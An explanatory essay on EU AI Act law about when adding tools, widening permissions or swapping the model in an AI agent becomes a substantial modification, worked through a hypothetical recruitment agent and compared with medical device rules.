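# When giving an AI agent new tools should count as a substantial modification

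## Agents, tools and the assessment they are measured against

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by calling tools, with little human involvement between steps. A tool is any external function that the agent can call, such as a search engine, a database, an email account or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and screen job applicants. In the European Union, some of these uses come under product-safety law. For those uses, a company must show that its product meets legal requirements before supplying it, and again if the product later changes enough. Under the EU's AI Act, a change that large is a "substantial modification". An agent can change a lot within hours, because much of what it can do depends on settings and connections that an administrator can alter without changing the underlying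 AI model.

### How an agent works

The model inside an agent is usually a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message on its own, so ordinary software around it does this. The software gives the model written instructions, the user's request, and each available tool's name, function and required call details. The model then produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, in a format the software can process. The software checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the call if they allow it, and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

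If a recruiter asks an agent for the five strongest applicants for a post, the model may request a search of the applicant database, then the text of each CV, then a second attempt at two files that failed to open, and then write its list, all without anyone having set that sequence in advance. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, name five features that distinguish agents from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (for example, by sending an email or making a payment) and adjusts its plan to the results. They treat tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

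A permission covers what the agent may do with a tool it already has: read or write, on which data, up to what limit, and with or without human approval. An agent that can only read an email account can summarise the inbox, while permission to send lets it write to strangers in the owner's name. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity gives a similar example, an email agent that needs to read messages but not send or delete them. How a limit is enforced also matters. A developer can write "do not send anything without approval" into the instructions, which the model will usually follow, or program the surrounding software to block any unapproved email, which works whatever text the model produces.

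An agent can be given new tools, wider permissions or a different model without any retraining. Training sets the model's internal numerical values, and connecting a tool doesn't change them. The administrator adds a description of the tool and a connection to it, and a model that could only draft a rejection can then send one. Widening a permission may only require ticking one box in a settings menu. Replacing the model, a "model swap", can be done by editing the line that names the model to use. The tools and permissions stay in place, but a different model now chooses which tools to use. Tools can also be combined to do things that neither would allow alone. For example, an agent that can read a confidential database and send email can email the contents of the database.

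### Product-safety law in outline

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, follows the same pattern as EU rules on toys, lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers set general requirements, and standards bodies translate them into technical standards. A product that meets the officially published standards is presumed to comply with the requirements. Before a product reaches the market, it undergoes a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. Afterwards, public authorities can inspect it and order corrections.

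The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the matching standards are late. Only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Until the others are published, providers have to work out for themselves what counts as, for example, adequate human oversight of an agent.

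Responsibility falls mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in the course of their work. If a software company sells a recruitment agent to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Often a third business develops the language model the agent uses. The Act has separate rules for a "general-purpose AI model", which can do many different tasks. The agent's provider must obtain the model's technical documentation and take its known limitations into account, but the model and the agent remain separate objects with separate obligations.

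The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission takes the view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, that the existing definitions of AI system and general-purpose model cover agents, though it calls its thinking on them "only preliminary". So an agent goes through the same procedure as a conventional program that scores loan applications.

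That procedure depends on the use, and some uses require a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments. For recruitment and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, apart from biometrics, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision, states that this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A provider of biometric systems can use internal control only if it has applied the relevant standards or the Commission's equivalent specifications. AI in a regulated product such as a medical device goes through that product's own procedure, which often involves a notified body.

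Under internal control, the provider checks its own documents and processes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the way it designed the system and will monitor it in use matches that documentation. A "new assessment" for a recruitment agent therefore means that the provider repeats these checks itself. No outside inspector has to approve the result, so the provider is usually also the one who judges whether a change was large enough to require a new assessment.

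The obligations attach when the provider places the system on the market, meaning its first supply in the EU, or puts it into service, meaning its supply for first use or the provider's own first use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider also judges the system's class at this point, before supply. The provider assesses the system as it stands then, for its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The recorded state of that system is the baseline for judging later changes.

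Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly relies on three assumptions that are brittle for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party's role is easy to identify. In the supermarket example, roles can be hard to identify because the chain's own administrator may be able to connect a new tool. A deployer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose, can take on the provider's obligations.

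### Which agents are high-risk

Most agents count as AI systems, and most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk ones. An AI system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is a product covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs assessment by an outside body. The second is when its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

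Whether an agent is high-risk depends much more on its use than on its technology. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both can run on the same model and call tools in the same way, yet the CV agent is high-risk and the note-taker is subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. An accounting agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. A clinical agent that suggests diagnoses may be a medical device. Coding agents, marketing agents and personal assistants are mostly not high-risk unless someone uses them for a listed purpose.

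Providers cannot always avoid the high-risk class by leaving a system's purpose vague. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it. This matters for general office agents, which providers often advertise by how many things they can connect to.

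Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not take a system out of Annex III. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the requirements for a high-risk system, so it cannot replace the others. Systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions or do preparatory work. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal characteristics by automated means.

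An added function can make exempt hiring software high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. A stand-alone tool that schedules interviews is exempt. The Commission's draft guidelines also exempt a program that only turns tasks and skills already defined by a recruiter into job descriptions. The same program is high-risk if it also evaluates CVs against the description and recommends candidates.

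An agent may have a dozen such functions, some harmless alone. The European Commission would judge linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, and it mentions agentic systems by name. A provider could not avoid the rules by splitting a ranking agent into exempt modules. Procedural functions can keep their exemption if they are "genuinely separable" and do not feed the decision. Separability is hard to establish, though, when one model calls every tool and each result becomes part of its input for the next step.

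These guidelines were a draft for consultation until 23 July 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts. They are still the most detailed official indication of how the Commission interprets the categories.

### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in application. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both, partly because the standards were late. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, has these dates:

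| High-risk AI system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

Products in Section B of Annex I, which now include machinery, remain mostly under their own legislation.

The Act's requirements apply to a high-risk system supplied before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a private employer's recruitment agent was supplied in November 2027, the size of a later change could decide whether the high-risk rules apply at all, which has to be settled before the question of a second assessment.

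### The recruitment agent and its seven changes

The different laws and proposals can be compared by applying them to one invented case. A software company (the provider) supplies a recruitment agent to a chain of shops (the deployer) after 2 December 2027. The agent's language model comes from a third company. Its intended purpose is to read CVs and rank applicants for entry-level retail jobs.

At the baseline, the agent has read access to the applications for a vacancy and produces a ranked list with a short reason for each place. It has no calendar, web search or email tool, and no access to records about existing staff. Recruiters read the list, decide whom to invite or reject, and send the messages themselves. The agent is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, and its provider has completed the self-assessment for this version and purpose.

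Some of the seven changes below could come in an update from the provider, while the chain's own administrator might be able to make others. Change 2 builds on change 1, and change 5 builds on change 4. The others each start from the baseline.

1. The agent gets read access to the recruiters' calendars, so it can find out when they are free.
2. It gets write access to those calendars and can book, move or cancel appointments.
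3. It gets a web search tool and can look up candidates, including material that they did not put in their applications.
4. It gets an email tool and can write to applicants. A recruiter must approve every message before it goes out.
5. Rejections no longer need that approval. The agent sends them itself, while all other messages still wait for a recruiter.
6. It gets access to staff performance records and uses them to rank current employees for promotion.
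7. A newer model replaces the one inside the agent. The instructions, tools, permissions and stated purpose remain the same.

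## The AI Act's test, part by part

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after its first supply or use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which range from risk management to cybersecurity, or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

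The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so there are no enforcement decisions. The most detailed analysis is *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe). The views are the author's own, but Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and they would presumably share the paper's preference for leaving routine updates alone.

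### A change to a system already in use

The definition covers any kind of change, whoever makes it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online copy of the Act's definitions, uses only the word "change", without mentioning code or training. CERRE gives the example of a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings screen to adjust the scoring weights for ranking candidates and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system may now favour different people, so its risks may have shifted. An agent's tools and permissions are the same sort of setting, so an administrator who connects a calendar has made a change. Whether that change is substantial depends on the rest of the definition.

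However, something has to change in the system itself. CERRE also describes a hospital that feeds the output of one AI system into another. One program scores each patient's risk before surgery. A ward monitor from another vendor uses the score to set its alarm, with a looser setting for low-risk patients to spare staff unnecessary alarms. The provider of the risk score then recalibrates it on newer data, as it had planned in advance, and the score becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward monitor now receives scores that differ from those its own provider tested it with, and its performance may get worse. Nobody has changed the monitor, so on a literal reading it has not been modified. Agents can have the same problem because they rely on search engines, databases and other services that someone else runs and can change.

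The change also has to come after the first supply or use. Anything earlier is development, and the provider assesses the finished result. Software companies blur this line when they test a new version on some users of a live service. CERRE points out that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before supply, but not testing in real-world conditions, for which high-risk systems have a regulated route with a testing plan, registration and informed consent. If the software company let a few shops try the recruitment agent with an email tool, it could not safely assume that it had not yet modified the system.

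It can be unclear which system has changed. Suppose the software company supplies its agent to two chains, with calendar access for only one of them. If both agents are the same system, the company has already assessed that system with calendar access, so adding it for the other chain is nothing new. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two stand-alone systems in use at the same time are the same. The Act deals with one system over time, and an updated system legally becomes a new one when the update is a substantial modification.

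### Not foreseen or planned

A change is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The provider would need to have described the change in that assessment, not just in a product roadmap, and shown that the system would still meet the requirements afterwards.

The provider decides how much to include, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A software company that assesses its agent with calendar, search and email tools does more work at the start and may be able to add those tools later without a new assessment. If it assesses only the bare agent, the work falls on whoever adds the tools, which may be the customer.

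Changes are measured against the initial assessment, not the previous version, so small ones can add up. Ferrario describes a system that sorts emergency department patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

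Ferrario argues that a system remains the same as long as three things do not change: its function, the commitments it has to meet (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and the overall degree to which it meets them. The new constraints and explanations altered the commitments, so the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned for these changes. Ferrario offers this as a way of thinking about the Act, not as a tested compliance procedure. Still, it shows why stable accuracy is not enough to establish that the system is the same, since accuracy is only one of the Section 2 requirements.

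The wording is slightly unclear about whether a change of purpose must also be unforeseen. CERRE assumes that it must. The answer makes little difference, because a purpose the provider had foreseen and assessed would already be part of the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed".

### When compliance "is affected"

The word "affected" could mean that the system no longer complies, or only that the change has some bearing on how it complies.

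If a change counted as a substantial modification only when it made the system non-compliant, the rule would add very little. A high-risk system that fails the requirements is unlawful whatever caused the failure, and a new assessment could only confirm that failure. The provider would also need to know the result of the assessment before deciding whether to carry it out.

But if any effect counted, almost every update would be substantial. The requirements include technical documentation that describes the system, so even renaming a tool would make that documentation outdated. CERRE mentions a personnel department that retrains its system on the last twelve months of applications, which might slightly shift performance between demographic groups. Requiring a new assessment each time would discourage the department from keeping the system up to date.

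CERRE takes a middle reading of the word. It would count changes after which a system meets the requirements "to a different degree", so that its risks change. Its examples are retraining that alters accuracy for particular groups and new functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. CERRE wants official guidance to focus on functions that bring new or heightened risks, and on changes that "significantly" affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. This reading is workable, but the word "significantly" is not in Article 3(23), and a provider that relies on it would be using an interpretation that no authority has adopted.

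The European Commission's *Recital 128* has a lower threshold. Recitals explain the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they are not binding and cannot override an article. Under this one, a high-risk system should count as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance. Because a possible effect is enough, a provider can often apply this test from a description of the change, before testing anything. The recital also refers to compliance with the whole Regulation instead of Section 2 alone, which would bring in other provider duties, such as quality management. It has no general exception for foreseen changes, only one for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined and assessed the changes beforehand.

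The recital's two examples are a change of operating system and a change of software architecture. Neither has to alter anything a user can see. A recruitment agent on a new operating system might rank the same applicants in the same order but have different security weaknesses. A system would normally stay compliant after either change, which is a good reason to reject the view that only a loss of compliance counts.

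The article and the recital can be partly reconciled. A provider could examine any change that "may affect" compliance, and get a new assessment if it finds that compliance "is affected". If the existing evidence still held, the provider would record its reasons and would not seek a new assessment. This is more lenient than the recital, under which the possibility alone should lead to a new assessment, but it follows the article, which is the binding text. An authority could also check the recorded reasons.

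An improvement can count too, because it also affects how a system meets the requirements. Another reason is that improvements are usually averages. A newer model might rank applicants more accurately overall but less accurately for people returning to work after a long break, and the provider can find this out only by testing the groups separately. In one of CERRE's cases, a vendor replaces the model inside a hiring system with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. CERRE says the outcome depends on whether the initial assessment covered such an update or the exception for continued learning applies, and it doesn't treat better or worse accuracy as decisive.

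### When the intended purpose changes

A change of purpose is substantial even if it does not affect compliance. Under Article 3, the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and the provider's sales material helps to define it. A provider could change the purpose without changing the software, for example by publishing a brochure that recommends the retail agent for hiring accountants.

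This makes the original description of the intended purpose important. A system can go beyond "ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs" much more easily than it can go beyond "supports recruitment", but a provider that chooses the broader description has to demonstrate compliance for every kind of recruitment. Ferrario recommends that providers describe the intended purpose more precisely, in terms that others can test.

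CERRE's main example is close to the promotion change in the recruitment case. A retailer buys a system that a vendor has assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The personnel department reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, which the vendor did not use to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. CERRE concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover them. The system's purpose has changed from ranking outside applicants to evaluating staff, and the new data and functions may also alter performance and risk.

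CERRE is less sure about a retailer that adds no data or functions but uses the system for all the jobs it advertises. It suggests that a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be presumed substantial, while an expansion within one listed use is ambiguous and needs official guidance. The Act is clearer than that, because the vendor assessed the system for entry-level retail jobs and a finance director's job is plainly not one. Article 3(23) also sets no minimum size for a change of purpose. A minimum may be sensible, but the guidelines or the courts would have to set it.

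### The Blue Guide and the extent of a new assessment

Recital 128 refers to a "commonly established notion of substantial modification" in EU product law. This notion comes from the Blue Guide, a European Commission notice of 2022 on how EU product rules work. It is not binding. According to CERRE, a modified product counts as a new one under the Blue Guide if it meets three criteria:

1. Its original performance, purpose or type is different, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
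2. It poses a different kind of hazard or a greater risk than before, judged by the legislation that covers it.
3. Someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the legislation covers that.

The Blue Guide has a parallel test for software. Updates and repairs can count as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance. The AI Act's definition resembles these criteria but leaves some of them out:

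| | Article 3(23) | Recital 128 | Blue Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the change | Compliance with Section 2 "is affected", or the purpose changes | The change "may affect" compliance with the Regulation, or the purpose changes | Performance, purpose or type changes |
| New or higher risk required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Exception for foreseen changes | Yes | Only for systems that continue to learn | Yes |
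| New supply or use required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

The difference over risk matters most. If the software company adds a screen on which recruiters must confirm each rejection, it changes how the agent meets the human oversight requirement, so compliance is arguably affected. But if the screen creates no hazard and raises no risk, the agent would not count as new under the Blue Guide. Since the recital ties the Act to the established notion, a provider can argue that "affected" also implies a change in risk. This argument is reasonable but far from certain to succeed, because lawmakers left the risk criterion out of the article, although they had included one in the Machinery Regulation a year earlier.

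Under the first subparagraph of Article 43(4), a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, whether the modified version goes to other customers or the current deployer continues to use it. The Blue Guide's third criterion therefore does not apply, and a provider cannot avoid the assessment because it has sold nothing new.

CERRE describes the result as a full new conformity assessment, but the provider does not have to redo all of the work. Under the Blue Guide, the manufacturer must update the technical documentation wherever the modification has an impact, but need not repeat tests or produce new documents for unaffected aspects. The recruitment agent's provider would repeat the internal control procedure. It could reuse, for example, its records of where the training data came from, but would need new evidence on whatever the change affected.

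It can be hard to tell what a change to an agent has affected, because a single model uses all the tools and their results. Before the provider relies on its old test results for the ranking, it has to check that the new tool hasn't changed the ranking, which may mean rerunning many of those tests.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's obligations. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines list three cases in which Article 25(1) imposes those obligations on distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. The first is when they put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system. The second, in point (b), is when they substantially modify a high-risk system and it remains high-risk. The third, in point (c), is when they modify the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk,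 including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The retail chain's administrator might need only five minutes to connect a web search tool to the recruitment agent. If this is a substantial modification, point (b) makes the chain the provider. The chain would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment for software it did not write.

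Point (c) requires no technical change. In CERRE's example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a high-risk purpose.

A company might instead give the chat system to all its employees as a general assistant. Personnel staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some also use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. CERRE finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose. If it is, many employers could become providers without noticing. If it isn't, an employer can get much the same comparisons from a general assistant without the obligations that come with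 a recruitment product.

Agents can raise this problem without any decision by the employer. CERRE considers a provider that adds tool use and planning to a general-purpose system, which a company then connects to its internal systems. During a broader task, the agent may contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody deployed it for. Point (c) fits poorly because it depends on someone modifying the purpose. Article 3(23) doesn't help either, since a system outside the high-risk class has had no conformity assessment to compare it with. The Commission's draft guidelines would close part of this gap, because under them a vague description of a system's purpose can make it high-risk from the start.

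The first provider still has duties after a customer takes over. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 25(2) in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reproduces the new text. The first provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", so the software company would keep its obligations for the agents of its other customers. It must cooperate closely with the new provider and give it the information, technical access and other help that it needs to comply, particularly for the conformity assessment. The amended text specifies three things that this includes where relevant:

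- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This answers part of CERRE's complaint, made before the amendment, that the scope of the duty was still undetermined. It is still unclear how the duty fits with trade secrets. A first provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. That option suits a company that sells a general assistant, but it appears to be of no use to the seller of a recruitment agent, because such an agent is already high-risk.

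Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it, and it binds the supplier as well. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list. Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. Breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) can now also lead to fines.

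So connecting a tool to an agent can have legal consequences even if it is not a substantial modification. If the software company adds a commercial search service to the recruitment agent, it will probably need such an agreement with the search company. CERRE also notes an unresolved overlap in the rules. A company that has forbidden customers to turn its system into a high-risk one may still have to help, as a supplier, when someone builds the system into a high-risk product, because Article 25(4) has no matching exception.

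The original provider may never learn of the change. CERRE finds no direct duty on a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified a system, and a provider that sells access to many customers over the internet may have no practical way to monitor how they all use it. The software company could go on believing that it is responsible for the agent, while the chain, unaware of Article 25, does nothing to meet its obligations as the new legal provider.

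### Changes to exempt and older systems

Some changes make the high-risk requirements apply to a system that has never had a conformity assessment. Article 3(23) does not fit these cases neatly, because there is no earlier assessment to compare the change with.

A system can become high-risk by losing the exemption in Article 6(3) for preparatory and other low-risk tasks. An agent that files incoming applications by vacancy and extracts contact details might qualify for the exemption. If its provider adds a function that scores the applicants, the agent is no longer doing preparatory work and becomes high-risk. The provider then needs a first conformity assessment. If a customer adds the function and so gives the agent a high-risk purpose, the customer becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c).

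The exemption requires a record that can help detect such changes. Under a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a provider that relies on Article 6(3) must still document its reasoning before it supplies the system, and national authorities should be able to request the document. The provider must still register the system, though with less detail than before. If the document lists the tasks that justify the exemption, anyone can compare a new function with that list.

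Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate. CERRE notes that Article 80 has a procedure for correcting a provider's classification if a market surveillance authority disagrees with it.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that predates a cut-off date comes under the Act once its design changes significantly. The European Commission's draft guidelines still give the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus tied it to the Act's new dates of application, so for a recruitment agent it is now 2 December 2027.

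According to another recital, the exemption for older systems covers the "type and model" of a system, not only the individual copies already in use. If the software company lawfully supplied one copy of its agent in November 2027, it could keep selling that type and model to new customers in 2029 without additional certification, as long as the design remained the same. If the design changed significantly after the cut-off, the provider would have to comply with all the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment.

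The Act's articles do not define a "significant change" in design, but according to Recital 177 the term is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Much the same test therefore applies to an older system: whether the change affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. An older recruitment agent that a company starts using for promotions would probably lose its exemption, even though Article 111(2) mentions only design. The test is awkward to apply because an older system may never have met the requirements and has no conformity assessment to show which changes its provider foresaw.

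"Type and model" and "design" fit a lift better than an agent. A provider could argue that it designed its agent to accept any tool through a standard connection, so adding a calendar uses the design without changing it. An authority could reply that tools largely determine what an agent can do, and that an agent able to reject applicants by email differs in design from one that can only write a list. Recital 177 is not binding, but it supports the authority because it gives more weight to the effect on compliance and purpose than to the technical design. This may matter a great deal in 2028, because companies that supplied agents before the cut-off will have a strong reason to describe every later change as minor.

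### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission has a legal duty to clarify much of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 96*, a copy of the provision with the 2026 amendments, lists "the practical implementation of the provisions related to substantial modification" among the subjects on which the Commission must develop guidelines. The Commission must take account of the state of the art and relevant standards, pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies, and involve the European AI Board, on which the member states sit.

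The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 listed guidelines on substantial modification as under preparation, along with separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. The Commission's announcement *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists the guidelines on substantial modification. In January 2026, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act*, an official EU news item from Interoperable Europe, reported that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of high-risk questions that year, but its examples did not include substantial modification.

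The draft classification guidelines, published in May 2026, restate the three cases in Article 25(1) and leave the details to the value chain guidelines, which the Commission was still preparing. In June, CERRE treated the guidance on substantial modification as forthcoming and proposed what it should contain. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft of that guidance. Article 96 sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product legislation, but no deadline for those on substantial modification.

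## Medical device law: significant changes and agreed change plans

Until the Commission publishes that guidance, medical device law offers the best worked examples. Device regulators have had to decide for years which software updates need a new review, and they have published lists of which changes do and do not. In the United States, a manufacturer can also get a future change approved together with the original product.

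The device rules apply directly to clinical agents that count as medical devices. For the recruitment agent, they are only a comparison.

### The European chart for software changes

The most detailed EU list of significant changes is in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), usually cited as MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1. The group is made up of member state representatives, and its guidance is not binding.

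This guidance covers only "legacy devices", which were certified or declared compliant under the directives that preceded the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers may keep selling them until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device type, provided they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. If they make such a change, they need certification under the Regulation to sell the changed device. The guidance therefore explains when manufacturers can no longer rely on an old approval, much as Article 111(2) of the AI Act does for older AI systems. It does not address when a device certified under the Regulation needs a new review.

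The guidance has a separate decision chart for software, with five questions. A "yes" to any of them makes the change significant:

1. Is there a new or major change of the operating system or any component?
2. Is there a new or modified architecture or database structure, or a changed algorithm?
3. Does a closed-loop algorithm replace an input that the user previously had to make?
4. Is there a new user interface, medical feature, channel of interoperability or presentation of data?
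5. Does the change worsen the device's balance of benefit and risk?

In a closed loop, software measures something, decides what to do and does it without waiting for a person. An insulin pump that sets its own dose from glucose readings works this way.

Only the last question is about risk. A manufacturer can answer the other four from a description of the change, before it tests anything. The group's examples make the questions easier to apply:

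| Subject | Not significant | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Routine update of a standard system such as Windows or Android | Move from Linux to Windows, or to a new Windows version if the device software has to be modified |
| Algorithm | Affects control of the device but not diagnosis or treatment | Affects control or operating principles and may alter diagnosis or therapy |
| Interface | New language, layout or graphics | Touchscreen instead of keyboard, or medical data in a new format |
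| Features | Printing, barcode reader, new report format | New medical function that may change diagnosis or therapy |
| Repairs and connections | Bug fix that restores the original specification, security update | Wireless link to continuous glucose monitors |

The examples in the middle column hold only if the change does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

Under the chart, any change to an algorithm is significant, which would include every retraining of a model, but the examples limit this to changes that may alter diagnosis or therapy. For diagnostic software the difference may be small, since almost any retraining could change the result for some patient.

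Two of the questions apply well to agents, because a new tool connects the software to another system and a wider permission can remove a step that a person used to take. Suppose a clinical agent proposes insulin doses that a nurse has to confirm. If the manufacturer removes the confirmation step, a closed loop replaces a required user input, and the change is significant even if trials show better glucose control.

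The answer is less clear for a harmless tool, such as a connection to the ward's calendar. Adding it is probably not a significant change, as long as nothing in the calendar affects treatment. The group accepts printing and barcode readers as non-medical features, and its only example of a significant new channel brings clinical data into the device. But a literal reading of "new channel of interoperability" would include the calendar connection.

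A separate chart covers the intended purpose. Adding a patient group or medical condition is a significant change, as is moving from professional to lay users, but restricting a device to fewer patients or conditions is not. As under the AI Act, promotional material counts as evidence of the purpose.

The manufacturer must justify and document its answer, and show it to an authority on request. If in doubt, it should ask its notified body, which can confirm in writing that the old certificate remains valid. The group also does not count changes made to comply with other EU laws as significant, unless they worsen the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer that adds event logging because of the AI Act should therefore be able to keep its legacy status.

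### Devices certified under the Regulation

If a notified body has certified a device's technical documentation, Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation requires that body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. The notified body then decides whether the device needs a new conformity assessment or just a supplement to its certificate. For other devices, the notified body's approval may cover the quality system, and the manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers.

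"Could affect" is close to the "may affect" of Recital 128 in the AI Act. The low threshold is less burdensome under medical device law because a manufacturer can have its existing certificate supplemented instead of starting again. The recruitment agent's provider doesn't have this option, because under internal control there is no certificate from an outside body to supplement.

A clinical agent can fall under both medical device law and the AI Act. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation by the certification company BSI, explains that the assessment procedure for devices also covers the AI Act's requirements. A notified body designated under both laws checks them together. Once the AI Act's requirements apply to devices in August 2028, the manufacturer will have to judge a new tool under both the device rules and Article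 3(23) of the Act.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations to let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on a change control plan. Changes within the plan would need no further approval. The proposal would also move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, alongside machinery. The AI Act's requirements would then reach medical devices mainly through rules adopted under device law, and Article 3(23) would largely stop being a separate test for them.

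The proposal cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. In July 2026, Naderi and colleagues still described joint assessment as the applicable procedure, so a manufacturer planning a clinical agent has to prepare for it.

### When a change needs a new submission in the United States

When a medical device needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer usually seeks authorisation by submitting a "510(k)", which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

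For a 510(k) device, a change needs a new submission if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval also covers changes that affect safety or effectiveness less than significantly, with some exceptions. Manufacturers record smaller changes in their own quality system files.

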